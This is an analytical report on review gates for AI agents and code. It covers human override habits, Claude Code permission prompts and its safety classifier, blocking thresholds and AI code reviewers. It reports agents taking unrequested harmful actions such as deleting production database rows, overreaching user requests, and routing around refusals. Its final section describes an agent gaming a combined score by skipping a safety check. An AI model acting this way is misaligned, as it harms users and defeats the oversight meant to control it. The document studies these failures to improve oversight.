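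A model that rarely misses any one instruction can still often fail to follow a whole list. Harada and colleagues, whose results Kutomanov summarizes, found that GPT-4o followed a single formatting instruction 94% of the time. When it had ten, it followed each one 85% of the time, but followed all ten in only 21% of its responses. Kutomanov also describes IFScale, a test in which models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. Given 500 words, the best models included only 68% of them. When models had many words to include, most of their errors were leaving a word out.

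The type of instruction may matter as well as the number. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave models eight formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session and tested them after 5 to 25 turns. Some rules required something, such as an incident number, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but it avoided bullet points in 73% of responses at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

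One possible explanation is that a required phrase reappears in the model's replies, which then serve as examples, whereas a prohibition gives the model nothing to copy. Gamage thinks the main cause is that the original rule gets less of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

"Prohibitions fade" is too broad a summary of these results. Gamage reports results for individual rules from only four models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly every rule throughout. In the other three, most failures came from the rule against bullet points, but the models mostly kept following a rule against the word "however". Two of these models also often failed to end their replies with a required phrase. Mittal (2026), also summarized by Kutomanov, gave models a second task at the same time and found that compliance hardly fell for prohibitions and fell most for requirements about the end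 of a response. Where in the response a rule applies may therefore matter as much as whether it is a prohibition.

A judge is less likely to omit a criterion because it must return a verdict on each one, and a program can detect any that are missing. In Rao and Callison-Burch's whole-rubric runs, every reply from Luna and Gemini was complete. Out of about 5,000 verdicts, DeepSeek omitted one and duplicated another, apart from five requests that failed. A judge can still return a careless verdict, which counting omissions would not reveal.

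The results about fading are more relevant to a reviewing agent that explores a codebase over many turns before it decides. If its instructions include "never approve a change that logs passwords", the gate can repeat that rule just before asking for the verdict. In Mittal's experiments, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

### The missing experiment

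None of these studies measures whether a judge misses more real vulnerabilities when it checks style along with security. The interference study came closest by adding unrelated criteria, but it counted how often verdicts changed, not how often they were wrong, and it gave every criterion equal importance.

A direct test would use code changes that contain known vulnerabilities, each paired with a corrected version. The judge would assess both versions against one security criterion alone, then again with 30 style criteria added. The vulnerable versions would give the miss rate in each condition, and the corrected versions would give the false alarm rate. Researchers need both rates because a judge that became stricter about everything would miss fewer vulnerabilities but also flag more safe code. They would also have to repeat each condition to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

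A few variations would help identify the cause of any difference. Using three style criteria instead of 30 would test whether the length of the list matters, and moving the security criterion from first to last would test the effect of order. The researchers could test for a halo effect by preparing a tidy and an untidy version of each vulnerable change. If the style criteria raised the miss rate mainly for the tidy versions, good formatting would probably be making the judge more likely to pass a change on security.

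Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15% would take several hundred vulnerable changes, so a trial with 50 could easily fail to detect it. At Luna's prices, running both main conditions once on 1,000 changes would cost about $10 in model calls. Finding enough vulnerabilities and confirming that the corrected versions are safe would take far more effort than running the model.

A team can give its security criterion a separate call without waiting for the result. By the earlier estimate, the separate call adds two or three dollars per thousand changes. The team should still test both arrangements on vulnerabilities from its own code, because the other criteria sometimes supply useful context and removing them could make the judge less accurate.

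## When do people start overriding a gate by habit?

People override a warning by habit when they dismiss it without taking in what it says, rather than reading it and deciding that it doesn't apply. Both kinds of override are usually harmless, because many of the warnings that people override are irrelevant. But when a warning is about a real danger, only a person who reads it has a chance of stopping the mistake.

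Hospitals have studied overrides for more than 20 years, because their prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, doses and drug combinations. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, describe overrides that look reasoned. Sanford Health, a US health system, alerts prescribers when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians continued with the drug in 4% of their responses when the patient had never been prescribed one of these painkillers, but in 51% when the patient had. They also accepted the alert more often if the last prescription was over 409 days old (71%) than if it was more recent (25%).

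An earlier prescription is some evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, so it is sensible for a clinician to consider it. The alert was also set to remove the drug by default, so someone clicking through without reading would probably have accepted it. The careless responses may therefore be among the acceptances.

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) describes behaviour that looks more like habit. An alert at a Singapore hospital prompted doctors to review whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, which can cause infections. Doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 73% within three seconds and 13% within one second, which is too little time to read much.

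Even some of these dismissals may have been reasoned. The alert returned each time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. The average patient triggered more than 30 alerts, and a doctor who already knew why the patient needed the catheter learned nothing new from them. Bad timing is another reason to dismiss an alert quickly. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and getting a prompt about something else.

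### What an override rate leaves out

Massmann and colleagues cite estimates that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. Expert reviewers in those studies judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Doctors can override most alerts and still make good decisions. Poly and colleagues include a study by Straichman and colleagues in which doctors overrode 96% of alerts, and 85% of those overrides were appropriate. In a study by Cho and colleagues of doses for patients with kidney problems, doctors overrode 78% of alerts, but only 29% of those overrides were appropriate. Inappropriate overrides therefore made up about 15% of all alerts in Straichman's study and 55% in Cho's.

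Alerts can be useful even when clinicians override most of them. An alert that changes one prescription in ten may still prevent serious harm, though Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, call alerts "near-futile" when clinicians override more than 90% of them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing with alerts. Most of those studies had weak designs, and the benefit appeared less often in randomized trials (8 of 13).

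Reviewing individual cases reveals more than the override rate does. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. That doesn't show whether the prescribers had read the alerts, because a doctor who dismissed every alert unread could get the same score if enough of the alerts were irrelevant.

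Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they oversee agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding hidden defects varied substantially. They also ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect, so visible activity wasn't a reliable sign of good oversight either.

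The approval rate has the same weakness at an agent's permission gate, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 permission requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful user who refuses those 10, plus 290 harmless ones because the agent has misunderstood the task, has an approval rate of 97%. So does a careless user who refuses 300 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones.

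A tester can tell these two users apart by planting a request known to be dangerous, making sure that approving it has no real effect, and recording the user's answer. Repeating this across many users gives their miss rate for that kind of request.

A miss still doesn't prove habit, because people can read a command and fail to understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A miss rate that rises as people answer more prompts would be better evidence of habit, since their understanding of commands shouldn't get worse during a session. The tester would still have to rule out tiredness.

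### A dangerous command among routine ones

In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval to run many commands. Approving a prompt isn't quite an override, because the prompt doesn't necessarily mean that a problem was found. But as with an override, the user may let something harmful through without reading it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic considers the 97% a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

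The gap between prompts and plans shows that users are willing to push back. But they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, which is less likely with a command to list files. Plans and previews of edits are also the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), while most approval prompts show only a raw command on one line. Careful users could therefore produce both figures.

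Anthropic's planted test is much stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate the full breakdown.

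| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person who clicks through every prompt is a poor backup for the classifier. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch.

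Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit would produce this decline, but testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving from other tools, failed to recognize the danger, or cared little about what happened in a test environment.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing was random. If it wasn't, the late group may have contained more people who clicked quickly, since they would have reached 50 prompts sooner. Tiredness could also explain part of the decline.

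Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also worked outside their own projects and had no data to lose. Even small stakes made people more careful in Busse and colleagues' bonus experiment, so developers protecting a real database might do better than 13.6%, though they would have to do far better to match the classifier.

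Anthropic's study shows that people perform badly when they must approve a long run of mostly routine commands. It can't show how many dangerous commands they would catch if they had to review only a few serious ones, because no group received prompts sorted by severity, or only the prompts that mattered most.

The software developer Willison (2026) agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

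Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the difference doesn't measure how much harm manual approval caused.

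### When people do read the prompts

People catch far more overreach by agents in some conditions than in others. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three ways of controlling the agent.

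| How the agent got permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the user | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

Users who were asked to approve each action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, so their answers depended on the content of the prompts. They were also selective among the unrequested actions, with 88% letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it post publicly that they were travelling.

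These users had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and had no coding to do while answering. More than a third of the prompts concerned an unrequested action, so refusing was a normal part of the task. The actions also differed, so the gap between 60% and 13.6% can't be attributed to any one of these conditions.

Showing people fewer prompts did not by itself make them more careful. In the second group, the model removed eight harmless prompts and left all seven unrequested actions among the remaining ten, yet users blocked slightly fewer of those actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few for a habit to form, in which case the filtering had little to prevent.

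The group with rules did worst, mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of the more cautious users had chosen "never" and so saw fewer of these prompts, which pushes up the approval rate among the rest. That can't explain the whole result, because the 40% in the table includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

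### Repeated alerts or too much work?

If reviewers override a gate because they have too much work, an organization needs more reviewers or fewer changes to review, but if they do it because the alerts are repeated and uninformative, it needs to change the alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

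The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The table shows the results for reminders, adjusted for other differences between the clinicians.

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in acceptance of reminders (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower (18% to 40% lower) |
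| Five percentage points more repeats for the same patient in the same year | 10% lower (5% to 14% lower) |
| 100 more visits per year | 1% higher (0% to 2% higher) |

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted fewer reminders, but clinicians who saw more patients did not. However, Ancker and colleagues measured workload crudely, by annual visits, and had no data on interruptions or time pressure, which may still lead to more overrides. The drug alerts were less informative because the typical clinician accepted almost none of them, so acceptance had little room to fall.

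Habit is only one possible explanation for the effect of repeats. A second identical reminder about the same patient often contains no new information, and a clinician who had a good reason to override the first probably still has it. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats. Ancker and colleagues could not check which overrides were appropriate, so their results could reflect either sensible decisions or habit.

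The researchers also followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no consistent decline in acceptance, which is evidence against the idea that every alert steadily loses its effect. Only acceptance of a flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

But it doesn't rule out habit. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and habituation can carry over to new warnings that look like old ones, so they may have been ignoring the new reminders from the first day. The catheter alert in Singapore is a better test of habit because its design differed from the hospital's other alerts and Wang and colleagues had records from its launch. Doctors took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond to their first alert and 2.4 seconds by their 60th.

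Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the strength of each doctor's habit. Their score starts at 0 and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each dismissal, or back towards 0 after any other response:

new score = old score + rate × (response − old score)

The response is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise. At a rate of 0.05, the score of a doctor who dismisses every alert reaches 0.40 after 10 alerts, 0.64 after 20 and 0.92 after 50. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on the rate. The pattern held for both junior and senior doctors.

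The formula can't show when a habit begins, because the researchers chose the rates themselves. The score is an average of past responses, weighted toward recent ones, so a doctor whose patients all needed their catheters could reach 0.92 through good decisions. The drop in response times is more direct evidence. Together with Anthropic's results, it suggests that people can become noticeably less careful within about 50 or 60 prompts, though neither study identifies a threshold.

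Ancker and colleagues also cite a small study directly relevant to mixed gates, in which Miller and colleagues had experts identify inappropriate overrides of alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. We would expect this association if the noncritical alerts diluted attention, but it can't prove that they caused the mistakes.

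For a code review gate, the nearest equivalent of a repeated reminder is a finding that returns with every new version of the change after a developer has dismissed it with a reason. The gate could record the dismissal and hide the finding until the relevant code changes. This would remove many uninformative repeats, but a mistaken dismissal would also last longer.

### When an override becomes permanent

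People who are tired of prompts can switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

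Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Some of these choices are probably deliberate. Bypassing the prompts may be sensible in a disposable test environment with no valuable data, but much less so on a laptop with access to a company's servers. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between the two settings.

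Experience with an agent can also justify giving it more freedom. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes earlier Anthropic research in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By the time they had completed 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Refusing can lead to more interruptions, because agents typically look for another way to do what the user just refused.

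In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they had chosen "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a moment's impatience can lead to a lasting permission. The same researchers built a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a limited set of similar actions, so one click can't approve everything a tool can do.

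*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and found automatic approval in 80 of them. We can't tell whether incidents are more common with automatic approval without knowing how often people run agents this way. The reports do show that damage occurs after users have switched off approval prompts.

Planted prompts can't measure how careful users with standing approval rules are, because those rules approve commands before any prompt appears. To know how well its permission gate works, a team would need to count broad rules and bypassed sessions as well as the dangerous prompts that people approve.

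## How accurate must a check be before it may block an agent's work?

A check should block an agent's work when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption its false alarms cause. The accuracy it needs therefore depends on how serious the problem it looks for is. A scan for leaked customer data can block on a weak suspicion, while a naming rule has to be right nearly every time. False blocks also make people less willing to heed later ones, so checks need to be more accurate than this comparison alone suggests.

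### The break-even probability

Suppose a check raises a finding that is real with probability p. If the gate lets the work through and the finding is real, the organization loses L. If the gate blocks the work and the finding is false, someone wastes F on clearing it. Letting the work through has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

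p > F / (F + L)

If a needless block wastes 15 minutes of a developer's time, the threshold works out as follows.

- **L = 100F.** A miss costs 25 hours, perhaps to rebuild a deleted database table. The gate should block if the finding has more than about a 1% chance of being real.
- **L = F.** A miss costs 15 minutes, perhaps to correct the sort order of a report. The threshold is 50%.
- **F = 9L.** A miss costs less than two minutes, perhaps to rename a variable later. The threshold is 90%.

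The formula assumes a correct block does no harm, because somebody would have had to fix the problem anyway. But even a correct block interrupts the work. If we count F against every block, whether or not the finding is real, the gate should block only when p > F / L. The threshold in the first case hardly changes and is still 1%. In the third case, p would have to exceed 9, which is impossible, so the gate should never block on the variable name, even when the finding is certain. For the same reason, a formatter should not hold up a merge just because its precision is near-perfect.

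### Adding the cost of lost trust

With a threshold of 1%, developers could face 99 false blocks for every real one, and many would stop reading long before the real one arrived. We can add this cost to the formula as T, the harm that one false block does by making people dismiss later findings:

p > (F + T) / (F + T + L)

Suppose a gate will block 50 serious defects over the next year, each with L = 100F. If one false block leads developers to override an extra 0.1% of those 50 blocks, T is 50 × 0.001 × 100F, or 5F. At an extra 1%, T is 50F.

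| Cost of a miss | No trust cost | T = 5F | T = 50F |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100F (deleted table) | 1% | 6% | 34% |
| L = F (wrong sort order) | 50% | 86% | 98% |
| F = 9L (variable name) | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |

These values of T are invented, and the real value would vary. One false block after a year of correct ones presumably does less damage than the tenth false block in a week. But even a small loss of trust can matter more than the wasted 15 minutes.

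One check's false blocks can also harm another check, because people who get used to false blocks from a naming rule may pay less attention to blocks from a password scan in the same queue. Separate queues should reduce that part of T, as long as the two kinds of block look different.

### What Google lets stop a build

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a program that searches Java code for patterns that lead to bugs. These attempts show how engineers respond to findings that are correct but not worth their time.

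In 2006, Google ran FindBugs over its whole codebase every night and listed the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual work. A small team then sorted the new warnings by hand and reported the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but only 640 were fixed. Many of the remaining bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

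For the third attempt, the team posted FindBugs warnings as comments in code review, where engineers already received automated comments about style and formatting. Google dropped this in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Users had lost confidence in the warnings because of effective false positives, and individual settings meant that colleagues saw different warnings for the same code.

The team responsible for Google's C++ compiler found that developers ignored the compiler's warnings, so it began turning selected warnings into errors, which stop the code from building. Before switching on a new error, the team fixed every existing instance in the codebase, so developers saw the error only when they introduced the problem themselves. Google then adopted the same approach for Java. By 2018, its C++ and Java builds showed no compiler warnings by default, and a finding either stopped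 the build or appeared in code review.

| | Stops the build | Appears in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Correctness only | Anything with a potentially significant effect on code quality, including style |
| Effective false positives | None | Under 10% |
| Fix | Easy, and automatic if possible | May need more thought, but comes with guidance |

One of the article's authors chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it later seemed to suit developers and matched limits at other companies. The limit is strict for comments that do not formally block anything. But Google's reviewers usually withhold approval until the code's author has dealt with every comment, including automated ones, so these comments can still delay a merge.

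Google enforces the limit through two buttons on each finding. Each day in early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times, and reviewers and authors clicked "Not useful" about 250 times. If complaints about an analyzer pass 10%, Google turns it off until its developers improve it. The true rate of effective false positives may be higher, because some people ignore a finding without clicking either button.

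A check can lose trust even when it is always right. One of Google's checks flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported that the check had miscounted. The developers were wrong every time, because the function recognized only one kind of placeholder and they had used others. The complaints stopped once the team explained this in the error message.

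The article acknowledges that Google's rule leaves some serious findings as comments only, because tools cannot always detect serious problems reliably and a build-breaking check must never stop correct code. By the simple formula, a 30% chance of a very harmful defect would justify a block. Google could set a stricter standard for blocking partly because it can usually correct a live service quickly and cheaply, which lowers L. The article warns that the balance may differ for aerospace or medical software.

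The article is an account by people who built the tools, not a controlled experiment. Only the third FindBugs attempt directly concerns lost trust, and the inconsistent settings may also have contributed to that failure.

### The same analyzer at two different moments

Facebook had a similar failure with Infer, a tool that looks for problems such as crashes and memory errors. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company ran Infer every night on its Android code and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers best placed to fix them. Facebook's engineers believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, yet the developers fixed almost none. When Facebook ran the same analysis on each new change and posted the results during code review, developers fixed more than 70%.

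Developers explained that a report about old code forced them to drop their current task and recall a different one, and that it often reached someone with no connection to the problem. During review, the author was already thinking about the code and had probably just introduced the bug.

The two sets of reports may also have differed in importance. Testing and months of use tend to expose the worst bugs in older code. In a Google survey, developers considered 74% of the issues flagged at compile time to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in checked-in code. Facebook's first batch was also small. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is strong evidence that timing matters as well as accuracy and severity.

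The case for blocking is also weaker when developers fix most of the problems raised in comments. If they would fix 70% of real findings without being blocked, the average loss from not blocking a real finding is only 0.3L, and the threshold for L = 100F rises from 1% to about 3%.

### Who deals with the uncertain findings

Facebook tolerated more false alarms when missing a problem would do more harm. It accepted more of them for possible crashes than for style problems, and more still for security and privacy. Even among ordinary bugs, developers fixed only about half of the data races reported by Infer, Facebook's code analysis tool. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Developers still valued the reports because such errors are hard to track down.

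Facebook built Zoncolan, a security tool that traces whether data from an outsider can reach a sensitive operation, such as deleting an account. It handles findings in three ways.

1. If a category of finding is very reliable, a bot comments directly on the change and explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw.
2. If a finding is less certain but worth an expert's time, it goes to the security engineer on call, who checks it and can block the change.
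3. The rest go onto a list that security engineers search after developers have merged the code.

Google and Facebook both protect ordinary developers from false positives, despite their apparent disagreement about them. Google requires high accuracy before a check can stop a build. Facebook sends many uncertain security findings to a specialist, and a finding is much more likely to be real by the time the specialist blocks a change. Specialist teams at Google also vet the results of some security and privacy analyses before deciding whether there is a problem.

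Suppose a type of alarm is real 5% of the time and each one takes a specialist 20 minutes to check. Finding one real vulnerability then takes about seven hours, which is time worth spending if the vulnerability would expose customer accounts. If the same alarms blocked developers, 19 out of 20 blocks would be false, and developers might start dismissing reliable security findings too.

In six months, Facebook prevented 211 severe security issues in new changes and found another 122 in existing code, although it had enabled only about a third of Zoncolan's categories for new changes. Facebook didn't compare this arrangement with one that sent every alarm to developers, so we can't tell from these figures how much the specialists contributed. The on-call engineer also has limited time. The system sorts findings largely by reliability, so a severe but doubtful finding can end up on the list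 for merged code, where it may be too late to prevent harm.

### How often do developers reject an AI reviewer's comments?

Developers often reject the AI review comments they reply to. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied CodeRabbit, an AI agent that comments on pull requests. They collected 31,073 of its comments that had received a reply, from 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

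That is more than five times Google's limit for code-review findings, but it covers only the 9% of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments in those projects that someone answered. Developers may have fixed the problems raised in the other 91% without replying, or ignored them. If they fixed them all, the rejection rate across all comments would be about 5%. If they ignored them all, about 96% of comments would have led to no action. We therefore can't tell from this study whether CodeRabbit meets Google's limit.

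The reasons for rejection are more informative than the overall rate. Lin and colleagues classified 297 comments by hand and used GPT-5.1 for the rest, after finding that its labels agreed substantially with their own. Developers rejected 24% of the answered comments because the reported problem did not exist. They rejected another 24% that were valid because they had chosen the simpler design on purpose or preferred a different style. The remaining rejected suggestions were redundant or outside the scope of the change. More than half of the rejections were not false positives in the strict sense, although most would count as effective false positives.

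| Subject of comment | Accepted | Discussed | Rejected as invalid | Rejected though valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the code works | 36.5% | 7.3% | 35.1% | 21.1% |
| How easy it is to maintain | 35.8% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 31.6% |

Developers rejected maintainability and functional comments equally often, but for different reasons. A gate could reduce rejections of maintainability comments by learning a team's preferences, but reducing rejections of functional comments would mainly require a better understanding of the code. The study provides little evidence about purely cosmetic comments, since only 13 of the 31,073 comments concerned naming or visual layout.

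If we treat acceptance as proof that a functional comment was right, p is about 0.37. Under the simple formula, CodeRabbit could block for any defect that does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless block. Adding 50F for lost trust raises that threshold to nearly 90 times. Severity and trust therefore affect the decision here far more than a few points of accuracy.

The comments date from September 2023 to September 2025, during which the acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month. Current reviewers are probably more accurate, but a team would need to measure the accuracy of the one it uses.

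Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a gate could hide them. The best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. If developers would reject 56 of every 100 comments, this filter would hide about 49 of those, along with 23 of the 44 that developers would accept or discuss. Losing half the useful comments might be tolerable for style checks, but a security check filtered this way could miss far more real defects.

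### Noise and serious defects in benchmarks

Unlike developers' replies, benchmarks with known defects can measure what an AI reviewer misses. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. When GPT-5.2 read each change once, it found 27% of the bugs and made 5.1 useful comments for every useless or incorrect one. When it also reviewed its own work to look for missed bugs, it found 33%, but the ratio fell to 1.95. These rates imply that the second method found about ten more bugs but made roughly 160 more useless or incorrect comments, or about 16 for each additional bug.

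The extra noise would be acceptable when checking for a serious vulnerability but not for a minor fault. However, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a second version of the benchmark by the same researchers, did not find this trade-off. It used three judges instead of one and tested four models, and self-review improved both detection and usefulness for every model. Pushing a reviewer to find more bugs therefore doesn't necessarily make it noisier.

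The precision figures in the first version, 3% to 5%, don't mean that 95% of the comments were wrong. Each pull request had only one labelled bug, so a correct comment about any other problem lowered the score.

In the second version, the stronger models found a larger share of the high-severity bugs than of the medium ones. With self-review, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%. The two smaller open models showed no clear difference. A model assigned the severity labels, and the reviewers could not run code or use tools, so these results are only a rough guide to how well a current agent would find dangerous defects.

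A reviewer can also make useful comments while missing most bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8% of the known bugs. A team that judged it by whether developers liked its comments might not notice how many bugs it missed.

Whether an agent should be allowed to block a change depends on how often the problems it reports are real, not on how many it finds. A scanner that detects only a third of leaked passwords but is almost always right should still block when it finds one. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers, "not gate merges", because even the best found only about a third of the bugs. That low detection rate is a good reason not to treat an agent's approval as proof that a change is safe, but it doesn't justify forbidding agents from blocking.

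Newer agents do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. The agents could explore the code and run it. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, reached 47.7%. The odds of detection were 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for milder ones, after adjusting for other features of the changes. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

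A team still can't use these results to decide whether to let the agent block changes, because every change in the benchmark contained a bug. The agent's first finding matched the known bug about 42% of the time. Suppose it reviewed the earlier hypothetical queue of 1,000 changes, of which only 10 contain a serious defect, and blocked each one on its first finding. It would block all 1,000 but correctly identify a serious defect in only about four, so p would be about 0.4%, below even the 1% threshold. In practice, it would probably raise nothing serious on many of the sound changes, but a team would have to test it on sound changes to find out how many.

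### When the agent receives the block

False blocks may do less harm when the gate returns the work to an agent instead of a developer. The agent uses computing time to deal with them, but it can't get used to them if it starts each task afresh. T could then be close to zero, which would justify a lower threshold than a person would tolerate.

But an agent may also act on a false finding and break working code. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit reported a critical fault that would make a program load new pages forever. The developer rejected the finding because the server determines whether another page exists. An agent without that information might have rewritten the paging code and introduced a real bug. F would then include the harm from that bug as well as the wasted computing time.

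One precaution is to have the agent reproduce the problem, for instance with a failing test, before it changes anything. A failing test makes a finding much more likely to be real, though not every security flaw is easy to reproduce. Reviewing agents don't often gather such evidence on their own. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the best model ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns and spent most of the others reading and searching.

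## Does a combined score push an agent towards the easy checks?

Suppose a gate scores every change on 20 checks. One is a safety check worth 5 points, and the other 19 are cosmetic checks worth 1 point each. A change passes if it earns at least 75% of the 24 points. A change that fails only the safety check scores 19/24, or 79%, so the gate accepts it.

With a safety weight of 7, the same change would score 19/26, or 73%, and fail. But if the team later added ten cosmetic checks and the change passed them all, it would score 29/36, or 81%, and pass again. Someone has to revisit the weight whenever the list of checks changes.

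The score also rewards doing the cosmetic work first, for example when an agent needs one minute to satisfy each cosmetic check and 20 minutes to close the security hole.

| Route to a pass | Points | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 cosmetic checks | 18 | 18 |
| The safety check and 13 cosmetic checks | 18 | 33 |

Cosmetic work earns one point a minute and safety work earns a quarter of a point, so an agent that maximizes its score starts with the cosmetic checks. If it stops as soon as it passes, it never reaches the safety checks. An agent with 39 minutes and a reason to earn full marks would complete every check, so the order matters only when time is short or the agent needs only a pass.

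Real agents don't necessarily maximize the score. Training a model on the score pushes it towards high-scoring behaviour much more strongly than letting an already trained agent revise its work, and most of the evidence comes from training.

### Paying for several tasks at once
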